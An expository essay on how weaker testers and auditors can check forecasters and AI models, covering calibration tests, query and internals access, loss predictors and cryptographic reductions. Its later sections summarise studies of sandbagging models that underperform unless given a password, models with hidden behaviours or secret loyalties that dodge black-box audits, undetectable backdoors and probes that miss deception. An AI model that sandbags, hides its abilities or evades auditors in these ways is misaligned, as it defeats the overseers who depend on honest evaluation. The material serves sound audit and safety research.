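An expert who reports the true probabilities fails the test only if the correct factors follow m when the chance of this was below ε. For any given m, that happens with probability below ε, so the overall probability of failing is also below ε.

A charlatan has to pass on every sequence, including those in which m is followed by its correct factors. He must therefore give the factors of every m a probability of at least ε before he sees them. Anyone could use such a charlatan to factor numbers. They would show him m, draw the next bit with the probability he announces, show him that bit, and repeat until they had a full list of factors. Each attempt is correct with probability at least ε, and they can check it by multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime. With ε = 0.01, 500 attempts find the factors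 more than 99% of the time.

Fortnow and Vohra consider it unlikely that any efficient program can factor large numbers, since many commercial cryptosystems depend on factoring being hard. The tester only has to check the factors Nature supplies, not find them herself. By padding the sequence with extra outcomes, she can run the test in linear time, so the number of steps grows in proportion to n.

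A final test takes even more computation to pass without knowledge. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and its hardest problems are probably much harder than factoring. These problems have interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier by answering random challenges. The tester reads the outcomes as a problem followed by the transcript of such an exchange. The forecaster fails if the transcript would convince the verifier, the forecasts treated each challenge as hard to predict, and they gave the prover's answers a combined probability of at most 1/n.

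Experts rarely fail, because nearly all random challenges have only one convincing set of answers, and if the real probability of that set is at most 1/n, it seldom occurs. A charlatan who passes whatever process generates the data must give the convincing set a probability above 1/n, so drawing answers from his forecasts about n times should produce it. He can therefore, in effect, solve every problem in PSPACE. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting programs.

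In *Expressible inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) built a test that no computer program can ignorantly pass, however slowly it runs. The test can run in linear time, and experts pass it with high probability as long as the real probabilities are fractions. It has no deadline, because if the deadline were known, a program with enough time could solve Sandroni's game by brute force. The tester may fail the forecaster on any day but never has to declare a final pass. Hu and Shmaya also proved that a charlatan who could solve the halting problem could ignorantly pass every test that a program can carry out. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no program can solve it in general.

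### When Nature is efficient too

The factoring test is hard for a charlatan to pass because it lets Nature produce sequences that are hard to predict. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) studied the case where Nature is computationally limited too. A test is complete if a forecaster who knows Nature's distribution can pass it with high probability. They proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm implements Nature, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every complete polynomial-time test with high probability.

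To see why this is plausible, suppose Nature is a fixed program that takes the weather so far and computes tomorrow's chance of rain in at most n³ steps. Fewer than 2n programs have at most log₂ n bits, and a list of them includes any fixed program once n is large enough. The charlatan gives each program on the list a weight and forecasts as if Nature had been drawn from the list according to those weights, updating after each outcome. If Nature had been drawn that way, his forecasts would be the true probabilities, and a complete test would pass them.

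Before the first day, the forecaster simulates the test with each program in turn playing Nature. He raises the weights of the programs on which he tends to fail, and repeats. After a modest number of rounds, he uses the weights from one round picked at random. This method, called multiplicative weights, guarantees him a high chance of passing whichever program on the list is Nature. It is the same minimax argument, but Nature has few enough strategies that an efficient program can solve the game. In cryptography, Chung, Lui and Pass use the same method in *From Weak to Strong Zero-Knowledge and Applications* to find one efficient strategy that works against every efficient distinguisher.

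However, n may have to be extremely large. A 100-bit program joins this list only when n reaches 2¹⁰⁰, so the charlatan's guarantee against it would begin after about 10³⁰ days. A longer list would cover the program sooner but would take about 10³⁰ simulations per round. The argument shows what is possible in polynomial time, but it doesn't provide a practical way to fool a test next month.

Fortnow and Vohra describe a Nature that picks two large primes at random, then outputs their product followed by the primes themselves. Any computer can do this quickly. Any forecaster who passes the factoring test on these outcomes can factor products of large primes on average. If factoring is hard, no efficient charlatan can pass the test, which seems to contradict the theorem of Chung and colleagues. The theorem therefore can't apply to this Nature and this test together.

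The two results agree if an efficient Nature must compute each day's probability from the visible history, with no hidden memory. This Nature is easy to run only because it keeps the two primes in memory while it outputs their product. Someone who sees only the product must factor it to work out the chance that the next bit is 1. The argument with the list of programs requires the charlatan to compute such chances for every program on the list.

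They also agree if completeness requires that an efficient expert can pass. Even someone who has this Nature's source code can't efficiently predict the primes, so she would fail the factoring test and the test wouldn't be complete. But in Fortnow and Vohra's definition, a test passes the truth if it passes a forecaster who announces the exact probabilities, however hard they are to compute.

Fortnow and Vohra's main factoring result also requires more of the charlatan, who must pass on every sequence, including one that contains the factors of a number nobody has factored. A program that outputs this sequence must either factor the number or have the factors written into it, and in the second case the program must get longer as the numbers do. No fixed, efficient program can cover all such sequences, so a charlatan who faces only fixed, efficient Natures can ignore most of them.

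The order in which the two sides choose also matters, because whoever chooses last, with somewhat more time, wins. The bad-sequence result shows that for every forecaster there is a test and a Nature that defeat him, and the theorem of Chung and colleagues shows that for every complete test there is a forecaster who passes it. If a forecaster's program takes n² steps, a tester with about n³ steps can build a bad sequence for him. A new forecaster whose running time is a higher power of n could then include that sequence among the Natures he prepares for, and a tester with a still higher power could build a bad sequence for the new forecaster.

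### Forecasts for days that never came

All these tests use only the forecasts the forecaster actually made. Suppose instead that he has to hand over a complete theory at the start, giving the chance of rain on each day after every possible history. The tester can then also look at what he would have predicted after weather that never happened.

A simple test shows how this helps. The tester uses the theory to calculate the probability that the first t days are dry and that it rains later. This probability falls towards zero as t grows, so she can choose a t that makes it less than 0.01. If the theory gives every day a 10% chance of rain, she can choose t = 44, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. She fails the forecaster if the first rain comes after at least t dry days.

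An expert fails with probability below 1%. A charlatan may choose his theory at random, but for any method he uses, there is a number T such that his theory's t is at most T in 99% of cases. If the first rain comes after T dry days, he fails at least 99% of the time.

To find t, the tester needs the theory's forecasts for dry spells longer than the one that occurred. If she sees only a new forecast each evening, she can't calculate t. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if a test rejects theories using only the data and the forecasts made so far, and passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, then a charlatan can pass it with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes, even if the tester has unlimited data. Shmaya proved a similar result for essentially every test that compares the forecasts made with the actual outcomes.

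*A nonmanipulable test* constructs a more elaborate test of complete theories, for which the sequences that expose a charlatan form a topologically large set. Such tests still have drawbacks. In the dry-spell example, the tester may never reach a verdict, and calculating t involves infinitely many future days. Pomatto notes that a charlatan can pass again if the tester must reach a verdict by a date she can fix once she has the theory. Fortnow and Vohra also object that the known tests of this kind are computationally infeasible.

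Testing is easier if the tester already knows something about the weather. Suppose she knows that every day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others. She can ask for that chance in advance and check that it is within 0.02 of the share of rainy days over 10,000 days. Experts almost always pass. No matter how a charlatan guesses, for some true chance of rain he passes less than 10% of the time. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, constructed a test that works with nightly forecasts when the order of wet and dry days carries no information. But Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a tester who knows this much could often learn the probabilities from the data and would not need the forecaster.

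In *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) change the forecaster's incentives. The tester pays according to how a theory performs, and an expert can gather more information before proposing one. Whitmeyer and Zhang argue that testing can then separate experts from charlatans, because experts are better at gathering information.

### A pass from a stronger forecaster

Calibration tests are among the easiest to fool. Hu and Shmaya note that for each calibration test in the literature, a forecaster who knows nothing about how the outcomes are generated can pass by following a polynomial-time rule. Such a forecaster doesn't need to factor large numbers, or even to be more capable than the tester. Passing shows that the stated probabilities matched the frequencies in that run, but it is hardly any evidence of knowledge when the forecaster knows the test and sees each outcome before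 making the next forecast.

A test is harder for a charlatan to pass if it requires calibration on many chosen sets of days, the sequential counterpart of multicalibration. A randomised forecaster can still be calibrated on the days selected by any fixed list of rules. But *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) shows that no algorithm can do this for all computable rules at once, at least when its forecasts cannot depend on its earlier ones.

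Withholding the outcomes until all the forecasts are in also helps. A forecaster who doesn't know yesterday's weather can't use it to predict today's. Suppose the weather is either always wet or always dry, and the tester requires the average forecast to be within 0.1 of the share of rainy days. No average is within 0.1 of both 0 and 1, so in at least one of the two cases a charlatan passes at most half the time. But some experts fail too. If a single coin toss decides whether every day is wet or every day is dry, an expert who knows only that will forecast 50% every day and fail. An exam of separate questions with the answers withheld works this way, and is a better test of a language model than a running series of forecasts with feedback.

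A forecaster can still hide what it knows. A model that can predict tomorrow's weather perfectly may instead give the long-run share of rainy days as the chance of rain every evening. It will pass the calibration test, just as a forecaster that can't predict the weather would.

A weaker tester learns more from problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a model assigns a high probability to the factors of large, randomly chosen numbers before it is shown those factors, it must have some way of factoring, and the tester can establish this even if she can't factor the numbers herself. A low probability doesn't show that the model can't factor, because it may be hiding the ability.

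## What access to code and internals gives a weaker auditor

A charlatan who can pass any test of his nightly forecasts may fail if he has to hand over his whole theory in advance, because the tester then has more to examine, even though she is no better at computing. For an auditor weaker than the model, this extra information may be more practical than extra computing ability. A hospital, for example, can give its reviewers the program itself, but it can't easily make them more capable than the program.

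### Four levels of access

The medical board that Dwork and colleagues imagine can have four levels of access to the program it audits. For each level, the table gives a predictor size that is always enough to pass. As before, s is the size of the testers and ε is the largest advantage allowed. The number of bits in a patient's file is d.

| What the board sees | Sufficient size of predictor |
|---|---|
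| Files and outcomes | O(s/ε²) |
| Files, outcomes and the program's prediction for each patient | O(s/ε²) |
| The same, plus answers to q queries about any patients it chooses | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| The same, plus the program's code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

In the bottom row, the testers can be any size up to a fixed polynomial in d and the length of the code, since a tester much smaller than the code couldn't read it. None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real outcomes are.

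Queries make the predictor so much larger because each repair adds the successful tester to it, along with about one copy of the old predictor to answer each of the tester's queries. If the tester makes q queries, the repair therefore multiplies the predictor's size by about q. With ten queries per tester, four repairs produce a predictor about 10⁴ times the size of the tester. A hundred repairs, the limit for ε = 0.05, would produce one about 10¹⁰⁰ times the tester's size.

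The true probabilities pass every test at every level of access, so a developer never needs a predictor larger than a circuit that computes them. The important question is whether a much smaller predictor would also pass.

### Checking hard answers with easy ones

Queries are powerful because an auditor can use a model's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. Suppose the cases in the parity example now vary in length from 2 to 100 bits. A circuit with two gates can take in only three values, so it can check a two-bit case and its outcome, but its advantage on longer cases is 0.

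Suppose the circuit can query the predictor once. Given a three-bit case, it queries the predictor on the first two bits, combines the answer with the third bit, and compares the result with the outcome. That is again three values, so two gates are enough. If the predictor is right about two-bit cases, this circuit can check three-bit cases perfectly. Another two-gate circuit can check four-bit cases by querying the predictor on three-bit ones, and so on up to 100 bits, not counting the gates needed to recognise a case's length.

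Suppose a predictor gets the parity right up to 40 bits and outputs 1/2 for anything longer. The tester for 41-bit cases will catch it. If all 99 lengths are equally common, this tester's advantage is 1/99 × 1/2, or about 0.005, so the guarantee fails only if ε is smaller than that.

Parity is easy to compute, so an efficient predictor can pass all these tests. Dwork and colleagues build a similar ladder from functions that get harder at each step. A predictor may be wrong on a few cases at each step, so they choose functions for which a tester can still recover the right answer by asking several questions.

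Their main hardness result assumes that counting cliques is hard. A k-clique is a group of k people in a social network who all know one another. In a network of d people, the obvious way to count k-cliques checks about dᵏ groups, and the result assumes that every method takes at least about d^(αk) steps, for some constant α. Then, for each k, there are outcomes and testers such that each tester takes only about d³ steps and asks roughly d questions, but any predictor that runs in much less than d^(αk) steps leaves at least one tester with an advantage of 1/(100k) or more. If α were 1/2, then with d = 1000 and k = 20, each tester would take about 10⁹ steps, and at least one would have an advantage of 1/2000 or more against any predictor that took much less than 10³⁰ steps.

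Another result makes a milder assumption, that some problems in PSPACE have no efficient randomised algorithm. It also shows that no efficient predictor can satisfy certain efficient testers that can query it. But generating the outcomes may take exponential time, and the testers' advantages may be much smaller.

Both results also apply to auditors who have the code, because they can run it to answer their own queries. The results don't show that the code reveals anything that queries can't.

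### The argument for query access

Dwork and colleagues say their work provides the first scientific grounds for the political argument that auditors of risk prediction programs, such as those many US courts use, should be able to query the program and not just see its past predictions.

The theorem supports part of this, since auditors who can make queries can run much stronger tests than those who see only samples, under the same limit on computation. On the clique outcomes, a predictor of modest size can satisfy every auditor of a given size who sees only samples, even though some auditor who can make queries could find a flaw in it.

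But these outcomes are specially constructed, and the theorem doesn't show that cancer survival or reoffending has a similar structure, in which the answer to a hard case follows from the answers to easier ones. A real auditor would also have to devise the testers, which the construction supplies. Failing such an audit wouldn't show that the developer had been careless, because every predictor that is practical to compute fails it. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on past predictions alone when queries are easy to make, but it gives no estimate of how much queries will reveal.

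It also assumes that the predictor is a fixed function, which answers an auditor's query exactly as it would answer in ordinary use.

Outside auditors of AI models typically have what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can query the model and see its outputs but can't inspect its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the internals, and white-box access, which gives a full one. The internals include a network's weights, which are set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. With black-box access, auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on the techniques they choose.

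Black-box audits also depend on what the auditors already suspect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to secretly serve someone's interests. Auditors with black-box access could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones unless they knew whom the models served.

### Predicting the model's losses

An auditor can also look for faults by trying to predict how wrong the model will be. The model's probabilities already imply an estimate of this. If it gives a patient a 90% chance of survival, its squared loss will be 0.01 if she survives and 0.81 if she dies. If the 90% is right, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. For a prediction f, the estimate is f(1 − f).

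A loss predictor is a second program that tries to estimate the loss more accurately. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved that beating the model's own estimate is essentially equivalent to finding a multicalibration violation. For the squared loss, the reason is a short identity:

(y − f)² = f(1 − f) + (1 − 2f)(y − f)

The term f(1 − f) is the model's own estimate, so the error in that estimate is (1 − 2f)(y − f). To do better, the loss predictor has to anticipate where outcomes tend to be above or below the predictions, which is just what an auditor function does. If its mean squared error is lower than that of the model's own estimate by α, the auditor function

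c = (loss predictor's estimate − model's own estimate) × (1 − 2f)

finds a violation of at least α/2. Conversely, any violation of size β found by a function of the form δ × (1 − 2f), with δ between −1 and 1, gives a loss predictor that is better by at least β².

Suppose 20% of patients get a predicted survival chance of 90% but 70% of them survive, and the other predictions are right. The average loss in this group is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A loss predictor that outputs 0.25 for the group instead of 0.09 lowers its mean squared error by 0.2 × 0.16², or about 0.005. The matching auditor function is 0.16 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.128 on the group and 0 elsewhere. The violation measured with this function is 0.2 × (−0.128) × (−0.2), also about 0.005.

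This method has a blind spot at f = 1/2, where the squared loss is 1/4 whether the outcome is 0 or 1. The constant predictor in the parity example always outputs 1/2, so no loss predictor can detect its errors, even one with access to the parity. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots.

They define three kinds of loss predictor, according to what each one sees:

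- A prediction-only loss predictor sees the model's prediction and nothing else. Beating the model's own estimate then reveals a failure of ordinary calibration.
- An input-aware loss predictor also sees the input, such as the patient's file, and can reveal a failure of multicalibration.
- A representation-aware loss predictor also sees some further description of the case. An internal representation consists of numbers that the model computed while making the prediction. An external one comes from elsewhere, such as another model or a doctor's notes.

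### When internals matter

Given the model and the input, an auditor could in principle compute everything in the model's internal representations. Seeing them therefore adds little for an auditor with enough computing power to run the model's calculations herself, but it may help a weaker auditor a lot. External representations, by contrast, may contain facts that no amount of computing could extract from the input.

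Suppose two models output 1/2 on every 100-bit parity case. The first can't compute the parity, while the second computes it but outputs 1/2 anyway. A two-gate auditor can tell them apart if she can read their internal values, because the second model's values will include the parity. Comparing the parity with the outcome takes one gate and gives an advantage of 1/2.

The auditor doesn't need to know where to look. If the model has a million internal values, she can compare each one with the outcomes of 40 cases. If every value behaved like a fair coin flipped once per case, the chance that at least one would match all 40 outcomes would be less than one in a million.

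Real networks rarely store a fact so conveniently. Access to internals also has theoretical limits. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if a certain problem is hard to solve, someone can plant a fault in one type of model that no efficient auditor can detect, even with a full description of the model.

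Gollakota and colleagues tested their equivalence on two public datasets, about credit card defaults and a bank's marketing, using six types of base predictor and four types of loss predictor. The worse a base predictor's calibration on its worst subgroup, the more the loss predictors improved on its own estimates of its loss. They barely improved on the estimates of base predictors that were well calibrated overall, such as random forests. But all the loss predictors were input-aware, so the experiments don't show whether internals help a weaker auditor.

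Liu and Yang (2026) tested the opposite case, an auditor far more capable than the models it audited, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained 32 small models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one fault in each of 24, such as predicting too low a risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. A script written with knowledge of the three kinds of fault found all 24.

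GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. Of its 1,089 checkable reports of problems, 60% failed a check that Liu and Yang had specified in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

They also gave it the weights of two neural networks without planted faults. With the weights, its formulas for these networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their outputs, compared with 94.7% when it could only make queries. This fits the argument that a strong auditor gains little from internals, though two small networks are weak evidence.

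### An auditing game on sandbagging

A dangerous model could look safe by deliberately underperforming on tests, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors with access to a model's internals could detect it.

A team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign. Three or four auditors had to decide which models were sandbagging. They were given a small model known to be benign for comparison. In phase one, they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. In phase two, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

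The auditors gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were counted as right if they gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%. They were right about one model in phase one and two in phase two, while tossing a coin would average two and a half. The rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their probabilities.

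The black-box methods did badly. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers and concluded that it was "the only model that should be deployed". They suspected Yew, even though it computed exactly the same function as the benign model they had for comparison. Changing the prompts raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by 8 percentage points, so they correctly suspected it. But benign models also improved with new prompts, sometimes by more than Cedar did.

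The auditors examined the activations with probes, which are simple formulas trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. Cedar's probe scores were clearly high on many tests, but the probes also gave false alarms on benign models and failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, so they missed Cedar despite good evidence against it.

The auditors' most effective method was to train a model on one correct worked answer from a test, then check whether its score on the whole test jumped. Large jumps on several tests exposed Cedar. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, where a later check found a jump of about 35 points. But Baobab, a benign model, also improved by 10 points on a science test, and the auditors continued to suspect it.

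Those false alarms matter less to an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do. Training on one worked answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the test the answer came from, and this worked without proof that they had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging in the short term.

A weaker auditor also needs a source of correct answers for the demonstrations. In the game, Claude Opus, a stronger model, supplied them as a stand-in for human experts. If only the audited model can do a task, no one else could write the demonstration. Training on other tests did expose Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task.

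Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of auditors, so their results don't give general detection rates. The models were also trained directly to underperform. A model that sandbagged to further its own goals might be easier or harder to catch.

### Who reads the internals

Access to activations is only useful to an auditor who can interpret them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't clearly weaker than Llama. It investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

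With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no internals; it used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but they made the auditor slightly worse than with conversation alone on models with stronger training against confessing.

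One difficulty was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. In one case, an auditor's tool found internal features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

A newer method trains one copy of the target model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with this tool found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Neither group had access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

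The tool also helped researchers trace a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the translated activations suggested the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

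The translations sometimes contain invented details, so auditors have to confirm what they read by other means. The translator also starts as a copy of the target model, so auditors who can't read the activations themselves are relying on a system about as capable as the one they are auditing.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether sharing a model's internals matters. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate role, called the observer, and answer questions about its own conduct. They scored the observer by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5.

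The observer averaged 0.907 on five evaluations of behaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. A more capable outside model that read only the transcripts scored 0.828. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer's success came partly from sharing the model's weights. But when the systems reasoned before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and a much larger outside model scored 0.822.

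This is some of the best evidence that inside access can make up for a lack of capability, though it comes from a single model and one evaluation had only 40 cases. But the observer and the model it reports on are the same network. Training the observer also changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers consider it plausible that a model trained to misbehave would corrupt its observer too.

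## Cryptographic reductions and which side they assume is stronger

Access helps a weaker auditor only if she has enough computing power to use it. Cryptographers have studied that limit for about fifty years, mostly as designers who want to show that nobody with limited computing power can break their systems. They can't test every possible attacker, so they rely on reductions.

### A reduction, step by step

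In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed an encryption method that relies on factoring being hard. The owner of the system picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. Anyone can encrypt a number m by squaring it and taking the remainder after division by N. The owner can use the primes to find the four numbers that m might be. Other people provably can't do this if factoring N is too hard for them.

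1. Suppose an efficient attacker can find a square root of a random encrypted number, given only that number and N.
2. Someone who wants to factor N picks a random number r, squares it, and gives the attacker the remainder.
3. The attacker returns a root s. The possible roots are r, N − r and two others. The attacker never saw r, so half the time s is one of the two others.
4. In that case (s − r)(s + r) is a multiple of N, although neither bracket is. Each bracket therefore contains one of the two primes, and a quick calculation of the largest common divisor of s − r and N reveals it.
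5. An efficient attacker would therefore give us an efficient way to factor. If there is no efficient way to factor, there is no efficient attacker.

If N = 77 and r = 10, then r² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the attacker returns 45, the difference from r is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If the attacker returns 32, the difference is 22, which shares the factor 11. If the attacker returns 10 or 67, the solver learns neither factor and tries again with a new r.

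The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. The factoring test for forecasters used the same argument, with the charlatan as the attacker.

### What the proof loses

The solver is always somewhat worse than the attacker it runs. Concrete security is the practice of calculating how much worse.

Suppose no method with t steps can factor a number of the chosen size with probability above t/2¹¹². (2¹¹² is a common estimate of the work needed to factor a 2,048-bit number.) The reduction turns an attacker who takes 2⁸⁰ steps and succeeds with probability p into a solver that takes about as many steps and succeeds with probability p/2. So p/2 is at most 2⁸⁰/2¹¹² = 2⁻³², and p is at most 2⁻³¹, or about one in two billion.

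Now suppose the system has 2²⁰ users, about a million, each with their own N, and the attacker wins by decrypting a message to any one of them. The solver generates all the other keys and puts the N she wants to factor at a random place among them. The attacker can't tell which N is the solver's target, so on average only one success in 2²⁰ involves it, and half of those fail as before. Her chance of factoring it is p/2²¹, so the limit on p rises to 2²¹ × 2⁻³² = 2⁻¹¹, or about one in 2,000.

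The assumption and the attacker's budget are the same as before, but the guarantee is a million times weaker. For an attacker with 2⁹¹ steps, the limit on the probability of success reaches 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though factoring N directly would take two million times as many steps.

The solver also takes longer than the attacker. If generating one key takes 2³⁰ steps, generating a million takes about 2⁵⁰. That adds little if the attacker needs 2⁸⁰ steps, but if the attacker needs only 2⁴⁰, the solver is about a thousand times slower.

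Theorems about polynomial time don't show these losses, because the product of two polynomials is still a polynomial. A loss in the proof doesn't mean that a matching attack exists, since a better proof might avoid the loss. But until someone finds a better proof, the theorem guarantees only the weaker figure.

### What the proof assumes

The conclusion rests on four premises:

- The hardness assumption is that no efficient method factors the numbers owners choose. Nobody has proved this. The evidence is that many people have tried for a long time and failed, so the guarantee depends on a track record in the end, though on one much-studied problem instead of on each new system.
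- The attacker's budget is a number of steps on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could factor N quickly, so the proof offers no protection against someone who has one.
- The attacker's access is limited to N and the encrypted messages. Suppose the attacker may also ask the owner to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choice. The attacker picks r, sends its square, gets back a root and, half the time, factors N. The steps that proved the system safe from eavesdroppers now break it.
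- The definition of success is recovering a random number. If the message is simply "yes" or "no" in a known encoding, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which one matches, without factoring anything.

A red team's report can state a budget, a kind of access and a definition of success. But it has no equivalent of the hardness assumption, because no one has shown that getting a harmful answer out of a language model would solve any famous problem. So when a red team finds nothing, that shows only that its own attempts failed.

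### Two kinds of pseudorandom generator

Whether a guarantee holds against stronger testers depends on what its designers wanted it for. Pseudorandom generators are an example, because theorists have built them for two opposite situations. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no tester in some class can distinguish from coin tosses.

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that looking random is equivalent to being unpredictable. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) gives a version for short strings, in which a bit looks like a coin toss to efficient testers exactly when no efficient algorithm can guess it noticeably more than half the time.

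A cryptographic generator has to fool testers that have more computing time than it uses. A phone that encrypts a call must run its generator in milliseconds, while an eavesdropper can record the call and work on it for years. So the generator takes a fixed polynomial number of steps, say n² for a seed of n bits, and must fool testers that take n³ steps, n¹⁰ steps or any other polynomial number. A tester that tries all 2ⁿ seeds will still recognise its output.

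Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson designed their generator in the 1980s for another purpose, removing the randomness from algorithms that toss coins. Suppose such an algorithm is right at least 90% of the time. If a generator fools it to within 10 percentage points, the algorithm is still right on at least 80% of the seeds. If there are few enough seeds, we can run the algorithm on all of them and take the most common answer. Here the tester is the algorithm, which is fixed before the generator is chosen, so the generator may take longer to run than the algorithm. This only makes the whole procedure slower.

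The construction starts from a function h that circuits of moderate size can't compute noticeably better than by guessing. Each output bit is h applied to a different selection of bits from the seed, and any two selections have only a few bits in common.

Suppose there are 1,000 output bits and any two selections share at most 10 seed bits. If a tester could tell the output from coin tosses with advantage 0.1, Yao's argument would turn it into a predictor that guesses one of the output bits from the earlier ones, with an edge of at least 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 over chance. Once all the seed bits outside that output bit's selection are fixed, each earlier output bit depends on at most 10 bits that can still vary, so a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries can supply it. The predictor and its tables, which have about a million entries in all, would then compute h slightly better than guessing. If no circuit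 of that combined size can do so, the tester can't exist.

This is also a reduction, and it loses both size and advantage. But the generator must compute h for every bit it produces, and its testers can't compute h.

### Which kind a strong model resembles

A model stronger than its auditors resembles the Nisan–Wigderson generator. It may pass their tests because its answers depend on computations they can't repeat. A guarantee about it covers only testers up to a size fixed in advance.

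The multicalibrated predictors described earlier are of this kind, and those built in the usual way provably have to be. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a predictor that works by running the testers on the case in hand may need on the order of 1/ε² runs to keep every tester's advantage below ε. For ε = 0.05, that is 400 runs, ignoring a constant factor. The result covers all known methods of building multicalibrated predictors, so none of them can produce a small predictor that fools every polynomial-time tester, as a cryptographic generator does. For each limit on the testers, there is a larger predictor that fools them, but no single predictor works for every limit.

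The comparison suggests that a pass is valid only for a limited time. If auditors have ten times as much computing power next year, they may be outside the class that this year's guarantee covered. Cryptographers allow for such growth when they choose a key size.

But the analogy is imperfect. An algorithm that the Nisan–Wigderson generator fools still gives the right answer. Being fooled doesn't harm the person with the umbrella either, because the decision was simple enough to fall inside the class. But an auditor usually wants to know how a model will behave in situations she can't check, so if the model fools her, the audit has failed.

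The generator also comes with a proof that it fools its testers, assuming h is hard. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, and crude audits of stated confidence still find many faults. A model stronger than its auditors can pass with hidden faults, but it won't necessarily do so.

A model also doesn't have to be stronger than an auditor to fool it. A cryptographic generator can fool testers that have far more computing time than it does, because it has a secret seed. A model could do the same if it had a secret that its auditors lacked, and so could a person who had tampered with the model. Auditors would still have this problem if they matched the model's general ability.

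A released model also faces attackers who may together spend far more time on it than the red team did. Protecting against them requires a cryptographic-style guarantee, which tests by a weaker red team can't provide. Filters that screen a model's inputs have a similar limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

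### Where weaker auditors can only guess

Suppose the best auditor in some class judges whether each of a model's answers is right, and she is wrong 20% of the time. Her mistakes may be concentrated in cases where she is only guessing, so her judgment of any given answer may be more or less than 80% reliable.

Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that such cases always exist, a result called the hardcore lemma. Thomas Holenstein proved its sharpest form. If every procedure in a class errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then some set containing a fraction 2δ of the inputs is one on which no procedure in a slightly smaller class does noticeably better than guessing. The set can't be any larger in general, because guessing on a fraction 2δ of the inputs already produces errors on a fraction δ.

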